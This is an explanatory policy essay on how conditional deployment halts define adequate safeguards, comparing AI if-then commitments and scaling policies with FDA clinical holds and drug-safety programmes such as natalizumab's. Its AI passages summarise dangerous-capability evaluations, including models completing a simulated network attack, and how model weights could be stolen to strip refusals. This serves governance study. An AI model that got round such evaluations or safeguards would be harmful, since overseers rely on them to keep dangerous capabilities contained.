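# How conditional deployment halts define and verify adequate safeguards

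## What a conditional halt has to specify

A conditional halt is a rule or demand that an activity stop, or not start, until a stated condition holds. Governments and companies use them for products that might do serious harm and whose risks are hard to measure before use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one already under way. In 2021 the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights asked states to suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI systems "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". AI companies have made similar promises about their own products. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early statement by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever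 the company's ability to build models exceeds its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

All three roughly have the form "no deployment until safeguards are adequate", where a safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Almost anyone can agree to that, largely because it leaves open whether a given product may go on sale. To settle that question, a halt has to specify six things: what triggers it, what standard the safeguards must reach, what evidence counts, who certifies the result, what happens if the certifier makes no decision, and what the consequences are for deploying anyway.

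### The six elements in a small case

A hypothetical city allows delivery robots on its pavements only once "their safeguards against hitting pedestrians are adequate". A company has forty robots in a depot and wants to start using them.

The trigger decides which robots the rule covers. If it covers only robots heavier than 20 kilograms, the rule doesn't apply to a company with a 19-kilogram robot, however fast the robot drives. Real triggers leave similar gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two AI models from April 2026 on a simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as "High", a level at which its policy requires safeguards, and introduced them. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its model triggered no requirements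 under that policy even though it did better on the test. Any limits Anthropic put on the model's release had some other basis. The paper proposes a shared trigger, any full completion of the attack within a fixed computing budget, which both models would have met.

The next element is the adequacy standard, the test that safeguards must pass before the halt ends. The city might allow the robots no more than one collision with a pedestrian per 100,000 kilometres. The evidence rule then sets what counts as proof that they meet this limit. The company's own logs would be easy to collect, but supervised driving on closed streets would be harder to fake, so the city asks for supervised driving. Rule-makers can easily forget the evidence rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one AI developer's promise to halt development of its most dangerous class of models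 until it has specified the safeguards for them. The promise does not require the developer to show that those safeguards suffice. The equivalent in the city would be to release the robots once the company had submitted a drawing of the brakes, without evidence that the brakes work.

The certifier is the person or body whose decision allows the release, here the city's traffic engineer. The company could also be its own certifier, as AI companies usually are under their voluntary policies. The engineer has sixty days to decide, and the default determines what happens if they pass without a decision. If the penalty is 50 euros per robot per day and a robot earns 200, the penalty is effectively a fee that the company can pay to run its robots anyway.

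With the other terms unchanged, the default determines what happens if the engineer's office is short of staff and doesn't respond within the sixty days. If the halt continues by default, the forty robots stay in the depot, possibly for years, although nobody has found a fault in them. If the activity proceeds by default, they leave the depot unchecked on day 61.

The burden of proof, which is part of the evidence rule, can produce the same reversal even when the engineer is diligent. Suppose the company has driven 100,000 supervised kilometres without a collision. If collisions happen at random, at an average rate of $r$ per 100,000 kilometres, the chance of a clean run of that length is $e^{-r}$. That is 37% for a robot exactly at the limit ($r = 1$) and 5% for a robot at three times the limit ($r = 3$), so at the usual 95% confidence, the clean run rules out only rates above three. If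 the company has to prove that its robot meets the limit, it fails, and it will need 300,000 clean kilometres to pass. If instead the engineer has to prove that the robot exceeds the limit, he has no collisions to use as evidence, and the company can deploy the robots on the same data.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI developers should carry the burden for a similar reason. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. The paper asks developers for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already prepare them. The drawback is that products that are in fact safe must meet the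 same requirement, so a robot that would never hit anyone still has to drive its 300,000 kilometres.

### Four kinds of adequacy standard

Some regulators set numerical risk limits, as the city did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

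A numerical risk limit lets outsiders check the decision, but only if someone can estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions, and they warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They advise companies to use the limit indirectly, to choose capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards) and to work out which safeguards would keep the risk below the limit. The company would then have to meet the resulting list of requirements from day to day.

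A list of required measures is the easiest standard to check. If the standard requires a robot to have two independent brakes, a bumper sensor and a speed limiter, an inspector can verify all of them in an afternoon. A looser version requires the best available technology and lets the list change as technology does. But a company can meet every requirement while its robots keep hitting people, because the list may miss a hazard such as wet leaves.

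Other standards weigh benefit against risk. Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues cite as a very vague risk threshold, allowed applications with a material risk of harm only where the company believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Under a standard like this, a product can pass without any change to its safeguards if its benefits grow. A delivery robot that carries medicine might be approved with a collision rate that would be too high for one that carries pizza. The requirement that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" is similar, but it weighs risk against the cost of further safeguards.

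The last option is to leave the standard to the certifier's judgement, so that safeguards are adequate when the engineer finds them adequate. The United Nations wording on high-risk AI also relies on judgement, though it doesn't name an engineer. A certifier using judgement can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, which the other standards handle badly. But outsiders have little to check the decision against, so they may be unable to tell whether it was sound or just convenient.

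### If-then commitments

The usual conditional halt in AI policy is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes its form: if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, then the developer must protect it with particular safeguards, and will hold back deployment or development until those safeguards are ready.

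Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if", or tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, where Karnofsky suggests "substantial" means more than 10%. This person has a college education but no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" has two parts. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (its numerical parameters) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

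The evidence is hard to obtain. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they succeed, but nobody will run it because it is too dangerous. Testers use substitutes instead, from harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty down to written questions in biology and chemistry. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but passing these easier tests is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had reached this "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most of the quick biology tests but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it was explaining why it was loosening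 its own policy, but the problem follows from the design of the tests.

The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that a red team try to extract the dangerous advice and certify the safeguards only if the team fails. It also recommends a buffer, so that the "then" takes effect when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. Without a buffer, a developer may discover the dangerous ability in a model it has already built and cannot yet protect.

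The idea took shape during 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposed using tests for dangerous capabilities to inform decisions about training and deployment. In September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a general statement of the approach, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky with help on framing and language. The name "if-then" seems to come from Bengio and colleagues, who urged companies to make such commitments to cover the period before regulation was complete. By February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety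 frameworks.

Conditional halts appeal partly because people who disagree about when, or whether, AI models will become dangerous can sign the same commitment. Strict safeguards are required only once models are dangerous, so a signer who thinks they never will be expects only to pay for a few tests. METR's version has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits and protections correspond closely to the trigger and the adequacy standard, evaluation supplies evidence about the trigger, and accountability covers some of the certifier's work. The version has no default for an undecided case and no penalty for going ahead, as one might expect of a promise that a company makes to itself. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also suggested an escape clause that lets a developer continue because less careful rivals are continuing, as long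 as it has exhausted other options and openly admits that its scaling is no longer safe. A halt with this clause can end without any improvement in the safeguards.

### When a condition has changed a release

A conditional halt can stop a release, delay it, or narrow it, for example to selected customers instead of the public. It is reasonable to attribute any of these effects to the condition if there is a dated order or announcement, an earlier planned release date, and a reason to think the release would otherwise have gone ahead. For a narrowed release, the earlier plan must also have been for a wider release.

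Suppose the robot company announces in January that it will start on 1 March. On 20 February the engineer refuses permission, and the robots start on 1 June. If the robots and staff were ready in March, the condition delayed the start by three months. It made no difference if the company was waiting for batteries until June anyway. Without the January announcement, an outsider couldn't tell whether the June start was late or had been planned all along.

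This test will miss real cases, because companies have little reason to publicise dates they missed or refusals they received. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* compared 103 letters in which the FDA declined to review a drug application with the applicants' press releases and securities filings. Applicants had disclosed any of the agency's reasons in only 11 cases. A refusal to review an application differs from a halt over safeguards, but companies have much the same motive for silence.

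Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If a rule has stopped nothing in three years, it may be ineffective because no product reaches its trigger or its certifier passes everything. Or companies may be fixing problems before anyone has to refuse a product. FDA guidance, for example, directs the agency to try to work with a trial's sponsor to resolve a problem before ordering a clinical hold, so the count of holds omits problems resolved this way.

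The best measurements of this hidden deterrent effect come from merger control. VoxEU's *Competition policy at work* reports a 2007 survey of UK legal professionals, which found that for every merger the authorities blocked or modified, companies abandoned or altered about five others. A Dutch survey implied a ratio of 7.5 to one. The column treats the British ratio as a lower bound because it leaves out firms that dropped a deal without consulting outside lawyers. The column's own statistical study, of 28 jurisdictions from 1992 to 2005, found that one additional prohibition led to 34 fewer merger notifications the following year. Remedies, meaning conditions attached to an approval, had no significant deterrent effect. If that carries over to other fields, a certifier who only narrows releases prompts fewer fixes in advance than one who occasionally blocks a release. The ratios are also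 all based on cases where authorities intervened, so they can't show that a rule nobody has enforced deters anyone.

A count may also be low because the people who apply the rule avoid finding that its trigger has been reached. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave this as one of its reasons for revising its policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Distinguishing this avoidance from advance repair requires a dated record of what the developer changed before the decision, and why. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. That would be advance repair, though the evidence is the company's own account.

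## The FDA clinical hold on drug trials

In the United States, nobody may ship a drug across state lines until the FDA has approved it. FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), a procedure for staff at the agency's biologics centre, explains that a company therefore needs an exemption to test an unapproved drug on people. The company requests one by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). If the FDA does nothing within 30 days, the exemption takes effect and the trial may start. To stop the trial, the agency has to order a clinical hold, after which the trial stays stopped unless the agency acts.

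### From application to hold

The rules for investigational new drug applications (INDs) are in 21 CFR part 312, and section 312.42 covers clinical holds. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, has the current text. If the FDA receives an application on 1 June and does not impose a hold, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) may give the drug to the first volunteer on 1 July, or earlier with the agency's permission.

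During June, a team from different disciplines examines the application. At the biologics centre, which handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies, the reviewers aim to send the sponsor their questions by day 21, "as resources allow". At least two working days before the deadline, they send their recommendation to the director of the clinical division, who decides. If the deadline falls on a weekend, staff contact the sponsor on the Friday before, because by Monday the trial could legally have begun.

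The FDA can also send the sponsor comments at any time, but these are only advice unless a hold order comes with them. So if a reviewer still has a serious doubt on day 29, the agency has to stop at least part of the trial or let it start, because it can't require another two weeks.

The legal grounds for a hold depend on how far testing has progressed. In Phase 1, when a drug usually goes into people for the first time, the FDA may order a hold if it finds any of the following:

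- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators named in the application lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure, which summarises the evidence on the drug for those investigators, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application contains too little of the required information to assess the risks.
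- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their reproductive organs or their offspring. This ground has some exceptions, for example where a parallel trial admits the excluded group.

The same grounds apply in Phases 2 and 3, which test in larger groups whether the drug works. In these phases, the FDA may also hold a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It has additional grounds for stopping trials without adequate controls. For instance, it can stop one because it draws patients away from a controlled trial, or because another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

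The main adequacy standard is therefore the certifier's judgement. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, and presumably a risk that would be unreasonable in a trial of a hay fever remedy could be acceptable in a trial for a fatal cancer. The ground about missing information matters just as much, because it puts the burden of proof on the sponsor, even though the 30-day default works in the sponsor's favour. The FDA can hold a trial without finding that the drug is dangerous if the sponsor's file has too little information to assess the risk.

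The FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include animal studies that don't support the proposed dose or duration, and a product that can't remain chemically stable throughout the testing. Other examples involve missing safeguards, such as a trial plan without checks for a toxic effect seen in earlier studies. A plan may also give every volunteer the drug on the same occasion, even though the drug could provoke a sudden and unpredictable reaction. Staggering the doses would limit the harm to a few people.

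The FDA can also hold a trial that is already running. The sponsor may not then recruit new subjects, and patients already in the trial should come off the drug unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. A full hold stops every study under the application. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one study or one part of a study plan.

### How a hold ends

The FDA can order a hold by telephone. It then has up to 30 days to send the sponsor a written explanation, which at the biologics centre also sets out the steps the sponsor should take. In practice, this letter replaces the regulation's broad standard with a list of requirements for one trial. The sponsor answers with a complete response, which addresses every issue in the letter. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, either lifting or maintaining the hold and giving its reasons.

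Suppose the agency calls on 30 June, a day before the trial in the example could have started. Its letter is due by 30 July. The sponsor does more animal tests and submits a complete response on 1 September, so the FDA must answer by 1 October. In July, the trial could have begun if the FDA had not responded. If the FDA misses the October deadline, however, the sponsor has to keep waiting, because the regulation forbids it to proceed until the FDA has told it that the hold is over. Under FDA guidance from 2000, the sponsor gets a telephone call about the progress of the review when the agency is going to miss the deadline.

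Congress introduced the 30-day deadline for replies in 1997. The FDA promised to meet it for at least 75% of complete responses in fiscal 1998 and 90% in the next four years, counting only commercial applications. These targets put some pressure on the agency, but it also decides whether a response is complete. If it finds a response incomplete, it has 30 days to tell the sponsor, and the 30 days for a decision don't start until a complete one arrives. A sponsor whose response is found incomplete twice could therefore wait months even if the FDA meets every deadline.

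The director of the reviewing division usually decides whether to impose or lift a hold. The regulation allows the director to lift a hold when the sponsor has corrected the deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency", so the list in the letter doesn't strictly bind the director. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration, first from the responsible reviewers and then at a meeting with their managers. The FDA can choose to invite outside experts to that meeting.

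If every study under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and it may terminate an application that has been inactive for five years. It can also terminate the application of a sponsor that breaks the rules. Termination ends every trial under the application and requires the sponsor to recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. If a trial poses an immediate and substantial danger, the agency must terminate the application first and offer a hearing afterwards. A sponsor that ignored a hold would therefore risk losing permission to test the drug at all, a far heavier penalty than a daily fine.

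### How often the FDA orders holds

In fiscal 2013, the FDA's drug centre, which reviews most conventional medicines, received 1,410 initial applications. A retrospective review of all of them, which provides the clearest hold rate, found that the centre put 125 (8.9%) on hold in the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical problems and then toxicology. The rate was similar for commercial and research sponsors, and for rare and common diseases.

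These data are unusually good for judging whether a condition changes anything, because each of the 125 applications would have taken effect on day 30 without a hold. Some sponsors may not have been ready to start that day, so the holds probably delayed slightly fewer than 125 trials. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Up to 62 did not, either because the sponsor couldn't satisfy the agency or because it gave up.

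An analysis of 33 cell and gene therapy holds that companies announced publicly between January 2020 and December 2022 found that the FDA had formally lifted about 80% by the end of the study, after 6.2 months on average. That average probably understates how long such holds last, because it excludes the seven or so holds still in place. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another adverse event, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan.

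The sample is also far from complete. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports 70 cell and gene therapy holds in 2022 alone, based on counts obtained from the biologics centre through a freedom of information request. Companies are presumably more likely to announce a hold when it interrupts a prominent trial, which would help explain why deaths and injuries are common among the 33 and manufacturing problems are not.

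Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, examined more than 1,000 applications that the FDA's drug centre received between June 2016 and June 2021. They classified the manufacturing quality problems in 147 commercial and 211 research applications on hold. These 358 applications are about 5% of the roughly 7,500 initial applications that the centre receives in five years, at about 1,500 a year. Dividing by the 1,000 examined would wrongly suggest that the FDA holds over a third of all applications for manufacturing reasons alone. The higher count for research applications doesn't show that research sponsors do worse than commercial ones, because that depends on how many applications each group filed.

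Pink Sheet reports that the drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022, of which 259 were full and 121 partial. This total includes holds on trials that were already running, many of them under applications from earlier years. The 2013 rate counts only new applications held in their first 30 days, so it can't be compared with the 25% obtained by dividing the 2022 total by 1,500 new applications, even though that figure is almost three times as high. It is safer to compare the drug centre's totals with each other. They rose from 198 in 2012 to 234 in 2018 and 380 in 2022, though the chance that a given trial is put on hold may not have risen.

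At the biologics centre, by contrast, holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. Applications in this field grew from fewer than 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020, so the rate of holds probably fell too. The centre's total for 2022, including other products, was 115 holds. This can't simply be added to the drug centre's 380, because the biologics centre counted by calendar year and the drug centre by fiscal year.

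### Two holds on one gene therapy

On 28 January 2026, REGENXBIO (2026), an American biotechnology company, announced that the FDA had placed holds on two of its gene therapies, RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome. Both use a modified virus to carry a working gene into the central nervous system of children with these rare inherited diseases. Severe Hunter syndrome causes irreversible brain damage.

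The FDA put RGX-111 on hold after a routine scan found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received the therapy four years earlier and had no symptoms. A preliminary analysis of the tumour showed that DNA from the viral carrier had inserted itself into the child's genome and that a gene that can promote cancer was overactive. This suggested that the therapy may have caused the tumour, but did not prove it. None of the other nine children treated with RGX-111 or the 32 treated with RGX-121 had a known tumour. The FDA also put RGX-121 on hold because the two products, their patients and their risks were similar.

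The company's chief executive, Curran Simpson, objected that these were separate therapies and that RGX-121 had a good safety record in more than 30 patients, some of them treated nearly seven years before. He also warned that boys with the disease would decline further during a delay. That harm is real, but 32 patients without a tumour are weak evidence of safety. If the therapy caused tumours in 9% of patients, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none among 32. The tumour in the RGX-111 trial was found only after four years, so a clean scan soon after treatment is also weak evidence. The regulation doesn't require the FDA to wait for a second tumour.

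In its first-quarter results, REGENXBIO reported that the FDA had lifted what the company now called a partial hold on RGX-121. It is hard to show that this hold delayed the drug's sale, because the FDA had refused to approve RGX-121 on 7 February in a separate decision. The reasons REGENXBIO gave for the refusal concerned the evidence that the drug works, including whether a chemical marker in the spinal fluid could predict a benefit to patients.

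The first hold led REGENXBIO to scan the spines of trial participants as well as their brains. The scans showed a small nodule or cyst on the spine in each of five boys who had received RGX-121 three to six years earlier. On 24 August the company announced that the FDA had ordered another hold. None of the five had symptoms, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. But doctors don't normally scan the spines of children with Hunter syndrome, so nobody knows how common such growths are in boys who never received the therapy. Only about 2,000 people worldwide have the syndrome, which will make it hard to compare treated and untreated boys.

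The case that there was a delay is much stronger here. *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026) reported that REGENXBIO said in June that the FDA had accepted its existing clinical data as sufficient and that it would apply for approval again. On 6 August the company still expected to apply in the third quarter, but on 24 August, in the same announcement as the hold, it no longer expected to do so in the near term. However, the findings and the hold delayed an application, which the FDA might still have rejected.

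Other holds have ended in different ways. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* (2026) records that the FDA stopped Biomea Fusion's diabetes trials in June 2024 and let them resume in September, after a safety review found no confirmed serious liver injury. The agency stopped Rapt Therapeutics' eczema and asthma trials in February 2024, and the company abandoned the drug for both diseases that November. A hold can thus become permanent without the FDA ever making a final decision that the drug is too dangerous.

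### Complaints about overuse and secrecy

Sponsors have disputed the clinical hold rules from the start. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which adopted the rules in 1987, acknowledged a number of objections to both the grounds for a hold and the procedure. In March 2023, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House health subcommittee, wrote to Peter Marks, then director of the biologics centre. They were concerned that the centre was putting cell and gene therapy trials on hold over problems that a discussion with the sponsor might have solved.

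Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29 and ask for so much that the answer amounts to a small marketing application. After several rounds, he said, "some trials never go off clinical hold". He also mentioned a suspicion that reviewers use such questions to buy time because the 30-day deadline is so short. The rules do create that temptation, because a hold lets the agency miss a deadline it would otherwise have to meet. Reviewers are also more likely to face blame for a death in a trial than for a trial that started late.

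Marks attributed the number of holds to the growth in trials, inexperienced sponsors, and applications that lacked key information. He also named his centre's workload as a factor, which fits but doesn't prove the suspicion about buying time. The counts only partly support the critics, since holds on cell and gene therapies, the subject of the letter from Congress, had already fallen by half since 2018, while those at the drug centre had reached a 12-year high. If discussion settles most potential holds, as the FDA maintained in its 2000 guidance, the remaining holds should mostly be difficult cases, but outsiders can't check this without a public record of the discussions.

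Marks promised to look for more agreeable ways of handling disputes. In December 2023 the biologics centre added the day-21 target for questions to its procedure. That would leave nine days for the sponsor to answer and the reviewers to read the answer, which is enough time to supply a missing document but not to run a new animal study.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Information about individual holds generally comes from the sponsors, and even the yearly totals for the biologics centre took a freedom of information request. Sponsors themselves may not know much at first. In November 2019 REGENXBIO sued the FDA over holds on an eye treatment, arguing that the agency had given it no advance warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. When the company announced its two holds in 2026, it was again waiting for the full letter each time. The regulation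 allows the FDA to send the letter up to 30 days after the call, and until then patients and investors have to rely on the sponsor's account of the call.

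## Drugs that may be sold only under conditions

A drug trial may begin if the FDA does nothing for 30 days. But when the company later applies to sell the drug, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date for a decision.

The burden of proof is on the company, which must supply "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug does what the label will claim. It must also supply enough safety data for the FDA to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. The effectiveness requirement mostly concerns the quality of the evidence, while weighing benefits against risks takes judgement.

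### Refusals and the letters that explain them

The FDA refuses a drug by sending a complete response letter, which the law firm Goodwin describes in *FDA's Push for "Radical Transparency"* (2025) as a formal notice that the agency has finished its review and cannot approve the application in its current form. Like the letter that follows a clinical hold, it lists the deficiencies and, where possible, what the company could do about them. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. REGENXBIO received a complete response letter in February 2026.

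Until 2025 the public could usually read these letters only if the drug later won approval. On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters sent between 2020 and 2024. The lawyers Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the vast majority were already available in the agency's approval files, and that every product in the batch had eventually gained approval. The batch is useful for measuring delay because each letter gives a dated refusal of a company's application, which can be compared with the date of the later approval. But it can't show how often a refusal is final, because it leaves out every drug that was never approved.

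On 4 September the FDA released 89 more letters, this time for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) called this a significant change in policy, since the public had never had access to such letters. The agency also promised to release new letters promptly. Outsiders can therefore check a company's account of a refusal against the FDA's reasons, which they generally can't do for a clinical hold.

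Safeguards matter for drugs that work but would do too much harm if doctors could prescribe them in the ordinary way. Regulators refuse many other drugs for reasons that patient monitoring can't fix, for example because the drug doesn't work or the factory can't make it reliably.

### The legal test for extra safeguards

For these drugs the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, a set of safety conditions attached to the drug's sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA must find that a REMS is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It has to consider how many people are likely to use the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug is expected to help, how serious and common the possible harms are, and whether the active ingredient is new. The statute assigns no weights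 to these factors.

A mild REMS may only require a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest conditions are the "elements to assure safe use". The FDA may impose them on an effective drug with a serious risk only if the drug "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless" they are in place. This comes very close to the general form of a conditional halt. If the drug is already on sale without such elements, the agency must also find that milder measures are not enough. It can then require one or more of the following:

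- Doctors who prescribe the drug have particular training or a special certification.
- Pharmacies, clinics or hospitals that dispense it have a special certification.
- Patients receive it only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
- Patients receive it only with proof that they can use it safely, such as a laboratory result.
- Each patient undergoes monitoring.
- Each patient joins a registry.

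The law also limits how restrictive these elements can be. They must be commensurate with the risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, particularly for patients who are seriously ill or live far from medical care. Companies also may not use the elements to block or delay generic competitors.

The company drafts and runs the REMS, and the FDA approves it. Only an official at least as senior as those who can approve the drug may decide that it needs one. A company that breaks the conditions can be fined up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, or up to $10 million if the violations continue. It also loses the right to ship the drug, which is the heavier penalty if the drug is successful.

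### Natalizumab's return to the market

The fullest example of the FDA deciding that safeguards were adequate predates the REMS law, which took effect in 2008. It involves natalizumab (Tysabri), a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which inflammation damages the brain and spinal cord. The drug seems to work by keeping white blood cells out of the brain.

The agency's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (FDA, 2006) reports that the FDA approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004, using the first year of results from two trials designed to last two years. In the trial of the drug alone, patients on natalizumab had 0.25 relapses a year, compared with 0.74 on placebo. This reduction was about twice what the usual first treatments had shown in their own trials. By the time of approval, 1,617 MS patients had received the drug,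 for a median of 20 months, and it did not appear seriously riskier than its competitors.

In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, told the FDA about two trial patients with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. It is caused by a common virus that is normally dormant. After discussions with the agency, Biogen Idec withdrew the drug on 28 February, and the FDA put the clinical trials on hold. About 7,000 patients had received up to three commercial doses. The company then found a third case by re-examining tissue from a man with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. He had died in December 2003, and his doctors had diagnosed a brain tumour.

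All three patients had shown signs of the infection by the month of the approval, but nobody had recognised them. One woman's speech and coordination began to fail in November 2004. Her doctors took this for worsening MS, gave her steroids, and continued the natalizumab until January. A routine scan of the other MS patient had shown an unusual lesion in October. These histories supported monitoring, but they also showed that it could easily fail, because PML can look like the disease that the drug treats.

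Biogen Idec next looked for more cases of PML. Of 2,248 eligible people from the MS trials, 2,046 took part in a re-examination, and 1,869 of those had received natalizumab. Almost all had a neurological examination and a brain scan. Three independent specialists reviewed the suspicious findings and found no further cases. A similar but smaller search among trial patients with Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis also found none.

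This left three cases among roughly 3,000 patients, or 1 in 1,000. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of regional recommendations for doctors, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000 for people who had received about 18 monthly doses on average. There was less evidence on longer use. Only 1,053 of the re-examined MS patients had received 24 or more doses in the main trials, and the two MS patients with PML had received 28 and 37. In the presentation *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014), Temple, a senior FDA official, called the rate a "major uncertainty" and recalled the question of whether it would rise with longer exposure.

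The evidence for the safeguards was even weaker. The FDA wrote in its briefing document that it was unclear whether regular neurological examinations, brain scans and tests for the virus were useful. Biogen Idec first proposed a voluntary programme for doctors and patients, then offered a mandatory registry after the FDA objected.

In March 2006 the FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether the drug should return to the market. Patients testified that they knew the drug could kill them and still wanted it back. The committee unanimously supported its return, for use without other MS drugs in people with the relapsing form of the disease. Members disagreed on whether patients should have to try another treatment first. The committee could only advise, so the FDA was the certifier, and it approved the return on 5 June 2006.

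According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. The FDA meant it for people who had not responded well to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell MS symptoms from PML. Patients also needed check-ups after three months, six months, and every six months from then on. Biogen Idec and its distributor ran the programme and reported on it to the FDA.

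The agency had strong evidence that the drug worked, a rough estimate of the risk over a year or two, and very little evidence that the safeguards would reduce that risk. It judged the package adequate because the benefit was large and there were few alternatives. Some of the conditions were also a way to collect the missing evidence; for example, the company had to follow 5,000 patients for five years.

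This is a clear case of a condition changing a release, because there was a dated decision and an earlier, wider plan. The drug was off the market for 15 months and returned for a smaller group of patients. The company chose to withdraw it, but the FDA controlled whether and how it could return.

Later evidence showed a higher risk than the trials had estimated. In 2008 two patients in Europe developed PML while taking natalizumab alone, which showed that the danger did not come only from combining it with other drugs. Temple counted 401 cases by September 2013. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 by June 2015, and an overall risk of about 4 per 1,000 patients, above the top of the interval from the trials. That interval may still have been right, because it described about 18 months of treatment and many patients had since taken the drug for much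 longer. Among patients who carried antibodies to the virus and had never taken immunosuppressants, Temple put the risk below 1 per 1,000 in the first two years, at 3 per 1,000 in the next two, and at 7 per 1,000 in the two after that.

These figures are not enough to judge whether the American safeguards worked, because they are worldwide totals and the mandatory registry covered only the United States. In Germany, Krämer, Tenberge and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab* that the number of new cases was not falling even though doctors now sorted patients by risk. But more patients were reaching the dangerous later years of treatment, so a steady number of cases could still be lower than it would have been otherwise.

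The conditions are still in force two decades after the emergency. The programme became a REMS in October 2011. When Sandoz won approval for a close copy of natalizumab in 2023, it also had to run a REMS. In July 2026 the FDA changed the date of Sandoz's yearly reports so that the agency could count PML cases accurately across all natalizumab products. Doctors still have to report to the programme every six months on whether each patient should continue treatment.

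### Whether anyone checks that the safeguards work

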